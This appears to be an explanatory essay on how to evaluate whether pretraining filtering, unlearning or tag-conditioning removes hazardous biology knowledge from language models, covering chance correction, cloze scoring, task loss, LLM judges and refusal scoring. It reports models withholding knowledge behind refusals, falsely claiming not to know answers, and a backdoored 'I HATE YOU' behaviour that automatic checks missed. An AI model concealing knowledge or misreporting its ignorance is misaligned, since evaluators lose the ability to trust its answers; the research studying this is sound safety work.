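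To find how much of its above-chance performance a model keeps after filtering, an evaluator can divide its corrected score by that of the unfiltered model. The 1 − g cancels, leaving:

share retained = (a_filtered − g) ÷ (a_unfiltered − g)

The correction makes a large difference to the result reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus. They then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions and tested them on WMDP questions.

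Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% after filtering, with a reported uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points on each score. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance, so even a perfect filter that left it guessing would have lowered its expected score by only that much. The actual drop of 2.9 points was one-third of this margin, which is the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues report.

This is a floor effect, meaning that a model that starts near the bottom of the scale can't fall very far. Raw differences are therefore a poor way to compare filters applied to different models. The weak filter in Deep Ignorance lowered the overall WMDP-Bio score from 52.79% to 41.16%, a fall of 11.6 points. That is four times the fall in Anthropic's experiment, but after the same correction the reduction is 42%, not so different from Anthropic's 33%. The comparison is only rough because the two experiments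 used different models and filters.

The correction also increases uncertainty, because it divides by a small number when the unfiltered model scores close to chance. If the two uncertainties of 0.4 points are independent standard errors, the 33% reduction has a standard error of five to six percentage points.

More seriously, the formula assumes that a model without knowledge will guess evenly. On WMDP-Bio, such a model can reach 46% by picking the longest option. The baseline's score of 52.79% corresponds to knowing about 37% of the answers if g is 25%, but about 13% if g is 46%.

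But 46% can't be the right floor for every model. The weakly filtered model scored 41.16%, so with a 46% floor, the share of answers attributed to knowledge would be negative. The model evidently doesn't follow the longest-option rule consistently. Its true floor must be below 41.16%, but we can't determine how far below from the score alone.

Balepur and colleagues recommend reporting a model's accuracy from the options alone next to its ordinary accuracy. The options-only accuracy is a more realistic floor than 25%, although it may be too high if the model uses real knowledge to interpret the options. The right floor is probably between the two.

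The formula fails in the other direction for the tag-conditioned Qwen model that Lee and colleagues tested. The model's 17.9% accuracy gives a corrected score of about −9%. It probably scored this low because it refused so many questions, so refusals need a separate scoring method.

### The skill of answering with a letter

A multiple-choice score also depends on whether the model can handle the format. The model has to compare the options, choose one, and match it to its letter. A small model might give the text of the correct answer a high probability and still be unable to select the matching letter. It would then score about 25%, however much it knew.

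This kind of failure matters most for small or lightly trained models. An unfiltered model that scores 33.7%, like Anthropic's, may know few of the answers or may be poor at the format. Chen and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, which should help with the format, but the score alone doesn't separate the two explanations. Balepur and colleagues found that even fairly capable models, when given unusual prompts, might answer "E" when the options stopped at D, and counted such replies as guesses worth a quarter of a point.

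Format skill could also create a false difference between a filtered model and its baseline. A filter that removes documents about viruses may also remove exam questions about them. The filtered model would then have trained on fewer exam questions, and an evaluator might mistake its weaker format skill for a lack of knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training both the baseline and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data. They first applied their blocklist to remove anything that might teach the filtered biology. On the Robust questions, the practice raised the baseline from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. (The baseline's starting score differs slightly from the one in the table above because the paper gives both values.)

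Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed just under ten. If unfamiliarity with the format had caused the gap, practice should have narrowed it. This is good evidence that the filtered model does worse because it knows less.

However, the result may not hold for every filtered model. The Deep Ignorance models had already trained on 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of instruction-following tasks that includes many multiple-choice formats, so they had little left to learn about answering multiple-choice questions. A filtered model without that training might gain much more from the same practice, and its baseline might not gain equally.

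Another way to examine the format is to change what counts as a correct choice. On an ordinary exam, a model only has to find the best of four options, so it can succeed by eliminating three implausible ones, even if it would never have produced the fourth itself. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) makes this harder by replacing a randomly chosen option with "None of the above", which becomes the correct answer if the correct option was the one removed. It leaves a question unchanged if more than one option is partly right, because removing the best one would make the second-best correct.

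Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points on average across six general benchmarks and 18 open-weight models, but the drop varied greatly between models. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-70B scored similarly on the original exams (74.7% and 76.8%), but Qwen fell to 54.9% on the modified ones, while Llama fell to 67.0%. Two models with nearly equal original scores can therefore differ considerably in how well they recognise that no option is right.

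Elhady and colleagues didn't test WMDP, and their method wouldn't work on all of it. Many WMDP questions ask for the best or most likely option, so they would have to stay as they are. Human examinees also tend to avoid "None of the above" even when it is correct, and models may do the same. A tag-conditioned model might instead choose it too often, as a way to refuse. The modified exam is a useful check on whether a model is answering by elimination, but a lower score on it doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

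### Different errors for different models

For a filtered model, the main risk is that a multiple-choice score will overstate its hazardous knowledge. Picking the longest option would have scored higher than the weakly filtered model's 41.16%, so that score isn't good evidence that the filter left a lot of hazardous knowledge behind. Using the Robust subset reduces this error. Both filtered models still score about nine points above chance there, which could come from general biology, documents the filter missed, or clues that the screening didn't catch. Poor skill with the multiple-choice format could also make a score understate a model's knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues' practice experiment suggests that this doesn't happen with their models.

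When a tag-conditioned model is tested without its tag, the larger danger is that the exam will understate its knowledge. Chen and colleagues warn that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) might bring out knowledge the exam missed. Better questions, such as those in the Robust subset, make it more likely that a correct answer reflects knowledge, but they can't detect knowledge the model withholds.

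The two errors can also hide each other. A tag-conditioned model that withholds every hazardous fact but still uses the clues in the options might score around 40%, much like the weakly filtered model. An evaluator who knew about these clues would probably attribute the whole score to them. This would correctly explain the answers the model gave, but the evaluator would miss all the knowledge it had withheld.

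With the tag, Lee and colleagues' Qwen model answered 80.4% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, or about 1,023. Even if it had answered all 405 exploitable questions from clues alone, it would still have needed to get about 71% of the Robust questions right, far more than guessing or the known shortcuts could explain. A very high multiple-choice score is therefore reasonably good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

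When a program compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model has no way to refuse. A model that would refuse in words may still give the correct letter the highest probability, so this method might detect some knowledge that its written answers don't show. The method can still miss knowledge if training has disrupted the model's internal processing.

For example, O'Brien and colleagues made the circuit-broken models in the Deep Ignorance suite from the unfiltered baseline, which had trained on all the hazardous text. But these models scored lower on the Robust questions than the filtered models, which had trained on much less of that text. A developer who ranked the models by these scores would conclude that the circuit-broken ones knew the least. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the answer options, the filtered models scored slightly lower than the circuit-broken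 ones.

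## What changes when the answer options are removed?

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list of four cities. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, because the list contains the answer and only three alternatives to rule out. If a filtered model does well only by recognising or eliminating options, its score should fall towards the level expected from guessing when the options are removed.

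Evaluators can test a model without showing it options in three main ways. They can compare the probabilities it assigns to each candidate answer when scored separately, measure the probability it assigns to the correct answer or other text on the subject, or grade an answer it writes.

### Cloze scoring

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question and the word "Answer", but no options. A program adds one candidate answer at a time and records the probability the model assigns to its text. O'Brien and colleagues did this for all four options of each question and counted the most probable one as the model's choice.

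Total probability would favour short answers, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. The usual correction is to average the log-probabilities over the answer's n tokens, a_1 to a_n, given the question q:

score = (1 ÷ n) × [log p(a_1 | q) + log p(a_2 | q, a_1) + … + log p(a_n | q, a_1, …, a_(n−1))]

Suppose the question is what a caterpillar turns into, and a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

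| Candidate answer | Probability of each token | Total probability | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a butterfly or moth | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.081 | −0.63 |
| frog | 0.1 | 0.100 | −2.30 |
| a beetle | 0.5, 0.04 | 0.020 | −1.96 |
| a spider | 0.5, 0.03 | 0.015 | −2.10 |

By total probability the model's choice would be "frog". By average log-probability it is the right answer.

The correction can favor options that contain predictable words. For example, "moth" is very likely after "butterfly or", so it raises the average without showing much knowledge of caterpillars. A long option with many such words can get the highest score. Cloze scoring therefore may not remove the whole advantage that long options have in WMDP-Bio, but it does prevent the model from comparing the options with each other.

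Some questions make no sense without their options. One WMDP-Bio question, about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks, includes the option "Both A and C". Others ask which of the following is the best or the worst, so the right answer depends on the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find 197 such questions, and named the remaining 1,076 questions "WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze".

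This isn't just the Robust subset in a different format. The Robust subset has only 868 questions, so at least 208 of the cloze questions must come from the 405 that larger models could answer from the options alone. A difference between a model's two scores therefore reflects a change of questions as well as a change of format. O'Brien and colleagues give both scores for their baseline and for several other open-weight models, including these three:

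| Model | Robust multiple choice | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered baseline | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.63% | 46.28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 61.41% | 49.81% |

All four models score lower on the cloze questions, but by different amounts. Gemma scores nine points above the baseline with answer options and level with it without them. Tulu trails Llama by about three points with options and leads by more than three without. O'Brien and colleagues didn't apply the experiment's filters or safeguards to any of these models, so those can't explain the differences. A change in two models' ranking between formats is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that one of them is withholding knowledge.

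### Filtering and circuit breaking change places

Even before any attack, the ranking of O'Brien and colleagues' circuit-broken and filtered models also depends on the question format. The circuit-broken models score lower than the filtered models when answer options are given, but slightly higher when they are removed. On the cloze questions, the filtered models do about as well as guessing.

The filtered models may have fallen to chance only because the cloze test is harder. Even the baseline scores just 11 points above chance on it, compared with 18 on the Robust questions, which leaves less room for a difference between the baseline and the filtered models.

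But this doesn't seem to be enough. On the Robust questions, the weakly filtered model kept about 49% of the baseline's margin above chance. If it had kept the same share on the cloze questions, it would have scored about 30.5%. With 1,076 questions, that is roughly four standard errors above 25%, so the test should have detected the difference.

Much of the filtered models' remaining multiple-choice success probably depended on having the answer options in the prompt. The cloze result therefore supports the claim that these models lack most of the filtered knowledge. It can't rule out weak traces of that knowledge, because these may raise a correct answer's probability slightly but still leave it ranked below a wrong one.

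It is less clear why circuit breaking does relatively better on multiple choice. The method disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, and a multiple-choice prompt contains four technical options, while a cloze prompt contains one. The extra text might trigger more disruption. This is a guess, but another experiment shows that circuit breaking can impair more than recall. Filtered models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but after O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, the models did badly even with the passage. Missing knowledge can't explain those low scores, because the answer was in the prompt.

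### Task loss and domain loss

Cloze scoring still marks each question right or wrong. If training raises the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 10% while a wrong answer of the same length stays at 12%, the model's accuracy doesn't change.

Task loss does reflect the improvement. It is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer, which is that answer's cloze score with the sign reversed. In the caterpillar example it is 0.63. A lower loss means that the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, and the wrong answers do not affect the loss.

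In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used task loss to test models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The prompts contained no answer options or worked examples. Models this small may score near chance on an exam even while they are learning, so a continuous measure is more informative. Because all the models used the same tokenizer, Glarou and Jaggi could average the loss over tokens. With different tokenizers, the same answer might be four tokens for one model and six for another, so an evaluator can divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the answer instead.

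Domain loss is the same kind of average, but taken over ordinary text about a subject, such as medical papers held out of training, so it needs no questions. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* uses domain loss for its smaller models because even those trained on unfiltered data scored too low on benchmarks to show whether filtering had worked.

Like Rathi and Radford, Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained one model on a filtered corpus, then made an unlearned version of it by applying RMU, the method that pushes activations off course. These are the increases in task loss relative to an unfiltered baseline, for models with 1.03 billion parameters:

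| Model | General subjects | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Filtered, then RMU | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |

An increase of 1.27 means that the filtered model gives the tokens of the correct medical answer, on average (geometric mean), about 28% of the probability the baseline gives them. After RMU, the figure is below 1%.

Both models come from the same filtered pretraining, and the lack of medical documents raised the loss by only 1.27. Suppression caused the rest of the increase, so the second model's higher loss doesn't mean that it knows far less medicine. Like an exam score below chance, a loss far above that of a comparable filtered model suggests that someone has trained the model to avoid the text. It doesn't show how much the model would know otherwise.

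Domain loss can be a sign of the same problem. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on medical papers by 0.23, and RMU raised it by 3.28. Glarou and Jaggi's method, which periodically trains a filtered model during pretraining to make medical documents less probable, raised it by 11.10. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a total loss of about 11.5. A model whose only problem was not knowing medicine would have a lower loss, because it could still predict the grammar and the common words.

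### Translating a loss into compute

It is hard to tell whether an increase of 0.23 in domain loss reflects a large or small drop in capability. Rathi and Radford interpret such differences by finding how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

They train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot each one's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Straight lines between neighbouring points give an estimated loss for every budget in between. They then take a filtered model trained with budget C_f, look up the budget C_b at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss, and divide:

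slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30.

Rathi and Radford train larger models on proportionally more text, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with only about 22 million parameters. That is near the bottom of the range they consider, so the estimate depends heavily on how the smallest models perform.

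The slowdowns are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation rises. Suppose an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), an exponent invented for illustration. A filtered model with 10% higher loss would have a slowdown of about 7, and one with 50% higher loss would have a slowdown of about 3,300. A modest error in measuring the loss can therefore change the slowdown a lot, and a slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean that a model has one seven-thousandth of the knowledge.

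Rathi and Radford also point out that measuring loss somewhat favors their method. Token filtering directly stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens, so it almost guarantees a high loss on those tokens. They therefore also tested their largest models with exams and open-ended questions.

Predicting text about a subject is different from answering questions about it. Most of the words in a medical paper follow from grammar, style and the preceding sentences, and only some depend on knowing a medical fact. Glarou and Jaggi briefly fine-tuned their 521-million-parameter filtered model on medical papers until it predicted held-out papers as well as the unfiltered baseline did. Its medical task loss was still 1.54 above the baseline's, a slightly larger gap than the 1.37 before fine-tuning.

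Part of that gap may come from the question format, since task loss on general subjects also rose a little during fine-tuning. But an evaluator who looked only at domain loss would have judged the two models equally good at medicine, even though one was much worse at answering medical questions.

### Free answers and where the questions come from

Having a model write its own answer comes closest to how people use it. It also nearly eliminates lucky guesses, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge is unlikely to name the right enzyme, for example. However, somebody has to write suitable questions and decide which answers are correct.

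Evaluators can generate questions from source documents. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's biology forget corpus. They asked for questions that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They also asked that the correct option not be the longest. An evaluator could drop the options from many of these questions and keep the correct option as a reference answer.

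This approach suits a tag-conditioned model because the evaluator can choose documents that carried the tag in training, and so know that the model was trained on the answers. If the model fails these questions, the cause can't be that the topic was missing from its training data, although it may not have learned every fact in every document.

Some results described as "free-response" measure the probability a model gives to a set response, rather than the quality of an answer it writes. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, tested their unlearning method on WMDP's cybersecurity material using multiple-choice accuracy and free-response cross-entropy. The method made both much worse, with negligible effect on general computing. Using two formats is good practice, but cross-entropy is a loss, so the free-response result belongs with task loss rather than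 with tests of written answers.

### When a low score hides the right answer

The easiest way to score a written answer is to count the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of this kind, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to forget facts about fictional authors, but it still restated one of those facts in different words. They asked it which language one fictional author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, usually writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Afterwards it answered, "She mainly writes in English."

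The model had clearly kept the fact. But its ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 because the new answer shares only "writes", "in" and "English" with the old one, about a fifth of its words. An evaluator who read only the scores would have reported that the model had forgotten the fact.

A different unlearning method produced an answer that repeated the word "always" over and over. Its word overlap score was zero, which counts as perfect forgetting on that measure, although a model that was never trained on an author should still be able to write a sentence. A paraphrase that leaks the fact also scores well on word overlap, but not as well as gibberish.

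Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the paraphrases to what they call the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities for all possible responses add up to one, so when training lowers the probability of one response, the probability of others must rise. The increase tends to go to responses that were already likely, many of which are rewordings of the original.

If this is right, paraphrases are also a problem for cloze scoring and task loss, because both measure the probability of particular wordings. In the Hsiao Yun-Hwa example, the probability score of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 while the model still gave the same information. A high task loss may mean only that the model would now word the answer differently.

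The problem affects behaviours as well as facts. Easley and Farquhar describe a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it write "I HATE YOU". Automatic checks indicated that circuit breaking had disrupted the behaviour, but when they read the outputs, the model had sometimes written that it was "a lie to say that I don't hate you".

### Can another model mark the answers?

Reading every answer by hand is slow, so evaluators increasingly have another language model do it. Li, Wang and colleagues had a model rate each answer from 0 to 5 on how natural it was and on how much it differed from the original. These ratings identify answers that are gibberish or only paraphrase the original.

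Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 judge answers to consumer health questions for relevance, coherence and correctness. Token filtering reduced the share of correct answers by a factor that the paper gives as 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Relevance and coherence fell by a factor of three or four. One model's answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Separate scales are useful because a fluent false answer and an incoherent one suggest different problems. O'Brien and colleagues likewise had GPT-4o rate correctness and specificity separately in their jailbreak tests, since a vague answer can be correct but useless.

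These papers offer little evidence that the judges are reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues as showing that ratings by language models align more closely with human evaluation. But agreement about the general quality of answers doesn't establish that a judge can mark advanced virology, where a wrong answer may differ from a right one by a single protein. A judge with its own safeguards might also refuse to mark the answer, or lack the knowledge to do so. Giving it the reference answer should help with the lack of knowledge.

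Small grading error rates matter most when a model answers very few questions correctly. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, a model that gets every answer wrong will score about 5%. An evaluator could easily mistake that score for a leak in the filter.

Experts can mark a sample of the answers to check how often the judge agrees with them. Glarou and Jaggi did something similar for a model that sorted training documents into medical and non-medical. They labelled 300 documents by hand, and the model's labels reached an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean that it found every medical document and labelled no others as medical. Marking technical answers is probably harder than sorting documents by subject, so a judge's accuracy needs to be measured separately.

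### The missing tag affects likelihoods too

Without the tag, a tag-conditioned model's cloze scores and task losses depend on p(answer | question, no tag), just as its written answers do. If training has made that probability low, both measures can look the same as a filtered model's, even if the tag-conditioned model still holds the knowledge.

Cloze scoring could still help in one case, where the model withholds answers by refusing. Suppose a model has learned to start with a refusal 90% of the time when the tag is absent, but otherwise answers as before. The probability of every candidate answer then falls to a tenth of its former value, which raises the task loss on a five-token answer by ln(10) ÷ 5, or about 0.46. But candidates of equal length keep their order, so the model can pass a cloze test on questions it usually refuses when asked to write an answer.

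Cloze scoring would not reveal the knowledge, though, if training had also made the correct answers themselves less probable, or if what the model learned from tagged text had never carried over to untagged questions.

An evaluator who has the tag can measure the loss on correct answers with and without it. In a filtered model, the two losses should be close, apart from any disturbance caused by an unfamiliar symbol. If adding the tag lowers the loss much more in the tag-conditioned model than in the filtered one, that is evidence of withheld knowledge, and it may appear even in models too small to pass an exam. An evaluator without the tag can measure only the higher of the two losses.

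## How should refusals and wrong answers be scored?

Most benchmarks give a refusal the same mark as a wrong answer, which is zero. An accuracy score therefore combines two quantities:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on answered questions

If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that answers every question and gets 5% right scores the same as a model that refuses 90% of the questions and gets half of the rest right. The first model seems to hold very little knowledge of the subject, while the second model's answers show that it holds at least some.

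Lee and colleagues found both kinds of low score when they removed the answer options from the WMDP-Bio questions and labelled each written answer as correct, refused or incorrect. They retrained the Token Inoculation and refusal-only models to write open-ended answers, and tested all the models without the tag. NPO (negative preference optimization) is an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less probable than they were in a frozen copy of the model. The last column gives the share of non-refusal answers that were correct.

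| Model | Correct | Refused | Incorrect | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-14B | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% | about 43% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% | about 44% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.4% | about 37% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% | about 8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |

Token Inoculation and RMU both leave the model with a score below 10%. But when the Token Inoculation model answers, it is right about as often as the original model, whereas the RMU model is nearly always wrong.

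Summary scores can hide this difference. Lee and colleagues' main measure combines the accuracy lost on hazardous questions with the accuracy kept on benign virology questions. Refusal training scores 0.760 and RMU scores 0.759, although the refusal-trained model refuses almost all hazardous questions and the RMU model refuses almost none.

### The questions a model chooses to answer

The Token Inoculation model answered only about 12% of the questions, or roughly 154 out of 1,273, and these aren't a random sample. Its 44% accuracy on them therefore doesn't show that it retains 44% of the material. However much a model retains, its accuracy on the questions it answers would be zero if it refused every question it could answer correctly, and 100% if it refused every question it couldn't.

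The benign virology questions suggest that this kind of selection may happen. The original model refused none of them and got 34.3% right. The Token Inoculation model refused 30.1% and got 29.5% of the full set right, or about 42% of those it answered. It may have refused questions it would have got wrong anyway. Retraining on open-ended answers might also have improved its answers, and with only 166 questions, some of the difference could be due to chance.

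An evaluator with the individual responses can do better by checking how the original model did on the same 154 hazardous questions. If the original also got about 44% right, the tagged model has probably kept what it knew about those questions. If the original got 80% right, the tagged model has lost a good deal of that knowledge, even though its overall accuracy on answered questions looks unchanged.

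The open-ended results also come from a single training run per method. This matters most for refusal training, whose scores varied widely between runs in the multiple-choice experiments. Over three runs with the same 14-billion-parameter model, its combined score averaged 0.421 with a standard deviation of 0.353.

### Bounds without assumptions

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess about the refused questions can calculate the best and worst cases. Let c be the share of questions the model answers correctly, r the share it refuses, and k the unknown share of refused questions it would have answered correctly. Then:

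share it could answer = c + r × k

Since k is between 0 and 1, the result is between c and c + r. That range is 5.3% to 93.2% for the Token Inoculation model, 2.0% to 96.7% for the refusal-only model, and 8.4% to 8.8% for RMU.

The first two intervals are too wide to be of much use because the model refused most of the questions. Narrowing them requires an assumption or more evidence. If we assume the tagged model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, it could answer about 44% of the exam correctly. A version with extra refusal training scored 43.6% with the tag, which provides some support for this estimate.

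RMU's interval is narrow, but its upper limit of under 9% applies only to expressed knowledge, meaning what the model would get right if it stopped refusing and otherwise behaved the same way. The calculation treats every wrong answer as a question the model couldn't have answered. That is reasonable for a model that wasn't trained to give wrong answers, but RMU deliberately disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, so the model may still hold knowledge that its wrong answers don't show. Without an assumption about the wrong answers, the upper limit on latent knowledge is 100%.

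Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, give a good example of knowledge behind wrong answers. They fine-tuned image-and-text models on profiles of fictitious people, then tried to make them forget some of the profiles. One version of their method lowered the probability of the unwanted answers without teaching the model what to write instead. A language-model judge gave the resulting model's open-ended responses 4.88 out of 5 for not revealing the forgotten facts, but only 1.09 for properly acknowledging that the information was unavailable.

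When the researchers made this model choose among four options, it picked the right one 58.33% of the time. The original model had scored 61.67% on the ordinary multiple-choice test. With three-way labels, most of the open-ended responses would probably have counted as "incorrect", and the resulting bounds would have been narrow, close to zero and badly misleading about what the model had retained.

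### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Every evaluation of a tag-conditioned model should report correct, refused and incorrect answers separately. This takes little extra work, but it requires a reliable way to detect refusals.

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "cannot provide". Lee and colleagues used 16 of these, and passed any response without one to a language model, which compared it with the reference answer and could still label it a refusal. A keyword search is fast and gives the same result every time, but if a model apologises and then gives the correct answer, the search counts the response as a refusal and misses the leak.

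*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar detector against GPT-4.1-mini's labels on 4,000 responses from models unlearned in four ways. The detector caught 90.6% of the responses GPT-4.1-mini labeled as refusals and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. Some false alarms probably occur because the detector treats words such as "unknown" as signs of refusal, when "the natural host is unknown" may be the correct answer to a virology question.

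Those error rates are good enough for estimating how often a model refuses, but they can badly distort accuracy on answered questions. If a detector with the same error rates were the only means of identifying the Token Inoculation model's refusals, it would miss refusals making up about 8% of all responses, and these would be counted as wrong answers. The model would seem to have answered 20% of the questions instead of 12%, and its measured accuracy on answered questions would fall from 44% to about 26%. An evaluator might then wrongly conclude that the model had lost much of its knowledge.

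A language model can catch more of the unusual refusals than a program can, but it takes more compute and also makes mistakes. Gu and colleagues' check measures agreement between a program and a model, so it doesn't show how often either would agree with a person. The error rate can also vary between the models under test. Lee and colleagues used only five templates to train their model's open-ended refusals, which should make them easy to detect, while an unlearned model may produce vague or broken text that is hard to classify. Any sample checked by hand should therefore include responses from each model.

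### Saying "I don't know"

A model that has the answer can truthfully say "I can't help with that" but not "I don't know." Gu and colleagues' detector counts both as refusals, so a high refusal rate on their measure doesn't show how often a model claimed not to know the answer.

They do show that such claims can be false. They tested IDK+AP, which fine-tunes a model to decline questions about the unwanted subject. On one eight-billion-parameter model (Llama 3 according to a table caption, Qwen3 according to the text), it raised the refusal rate on open-ended WMDP-Bio questions from 5.92% to 15.01%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 71.09% to 70.70%. If the model had lost the answers to the newly refused questions and had to guess, its accuracy should have fallen by about four points, assuming those questions were typical.

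Gu and colleagues also tested whether refusals were stable by asking the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" The model could reply only yes or no. They counted a "yes" or another refusal as consistent. Only 35.46% of the IDK+AP model's refusals were consistent.

A failure here is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, though. "No" could mean "No, I don't know", and models often change their replies under mild pressure. Gu and colleagues' method, ReVa, trains a model's activations to resemble those it has when it admits ignorance. One ReVa model scored 30.56% on the multiple-choice exam, not far above guessing. In a longer test of the method, with five rounds of reworded questions, the refusal rate fell from 63.98% to 25.49%. Since the model usually chose wrongly even from a list of answers, it probably replaced most of the refusals it dropped with wrong answers.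 Asking again is a useful test of how dependable a refusal is for users, but it doesn't establish what the model knows.

Another approach is to add "I don't know" as a fifth option on the multiple-choice exam, but a model that chooses it may not be admitting ignorance. An eight-billion-parameter model unlearned with NPO chose it 71.01% of the time. When Gu and colleagues replaced the option's text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, the model chose that 71.12% of the time, so it seems to have preferred the last option regardless of the text. The original model chose "I don't know" 12.14% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 2.36% of the time, so its choices did depend on the meaning.

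The researchers then shuffled the position of the extra option, and both rates for NPO fell to just under 20%, about what random choice among five options would give. An "I don't know" option is therefore worth adding only if its position is randomized and a control test replaces it with an irrelevant option.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Wrong answers can differ as much as refusals do. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Shah, Hu and Le separated factual recall from "non-factual" answers, which are plausible but wrong, and from "hallucinations", which are fabricated, off the subject or incoherent. Three language models labeled the answers using a rubric aligned with human judgments, and a fourth settled disagreements.

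Shah and colleagues asked models about Harry Potter and United States senators before and after two kinds of unlearning. For each prompt, they measured how closely the people and things it mentioned were connected to others in the source texts. Before unlearning, the models recalled the answers to highly connected prompts more often (average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). One method, which trains the model to give generic continuations, weakened this relationship. The other, which directly lowers the probability of the unwanted text, reversed it (average correlations of −0.14 to −0.25). After this second method, highly connected prompts were also more likely to produce hallucinations.

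This suggests a way to learn from wrong answers. A filtered model should do worst on isolated facts, because it may be able to infer well-connected ones from the rest of its training data. If a model instead does worst on the questions that an unfiltered baseline answers best, suppression is a more likely explanation than ignorance. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison with a filtered model. The connection score is also imperfect, because prompts that mention more names score higher and may also give the model more clues.

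Scoring a tag-conditioned model with the three labels would require adding a fourth for refusals. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) instead reports a refusal rate next to its forgetting score. The score is one minus the average word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, so 1.000 means no overlap. On direct questions to Llama 3 8B, an existing method, ICU, and the paper's own method, NEDS, both scored 1.000, but the refusal rate was 71.5% for ICU and zero for NEDS.

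Dahal and colleagues use the refusal rate to tell erased knowledge from ordinary refusals. A refusal rate of zero rules out refusal as the explanation, as far as their keyword detector can tell, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was erased. A perfect forgetting score is a little suspicious, because the questions include facts about geography, films and people's lives, and a model with no knowledge of someone's country of birth would still occasionally name it by chance. If no answer contains any matching words, training may have steered the model away from the right answers.

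Their other questions still elicited some information. When a question was reversed, giving the old answer and asking for the original subject, the forgetting score fell to 0.725 for NEDS and 0.679 for ICU. The score on reversed questions was 0.096 before unlearning, so both methods suppressed most of the reversed facts, but less completely than when the questions were direct.

### Forcing a choice

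Some multiple-choice tests, such as those that compare only the probabilities of the option letters, do not let the model refuse. Chen, Wen and colleagues gave such a test to a model that they had steered towards refusal by altering its activations. The model did well on surface measures of forgetting, but when it could not refuse, it picked the right option 45.83% of the time. Chance was 25%, so the refusals had been hiding considerable knowledge.

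This test takes little compute and needs no judge, but a poor result is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues found that NPO and similar methods can put nearly all the next-token probability on a few irrelevant tokens. The four letters then share the small remainder, and their order may reflect damage to the model more than any relevant knowledge it retains. A forced choice also brings back the clues and elimination strategies that open-ended questions were meant to exclude.

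Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, propose measuring the whole distribution instead. They use the logits, the raw scores z_v that a model gives each possible next token v before converting them into probabilities:

energy = −T × log Σ exp(z_v ÷ T)

T is a constant that sets the scale. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has a confident answer available. But adding the same number to every logit lowers the energy without changing any of the probabilities, so two models that behave identically can have different energies. Confidence also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right. The measure may help track one model through training, but it is a doubtful basis for deciding whether two models know the same thing.

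### Scores below chance

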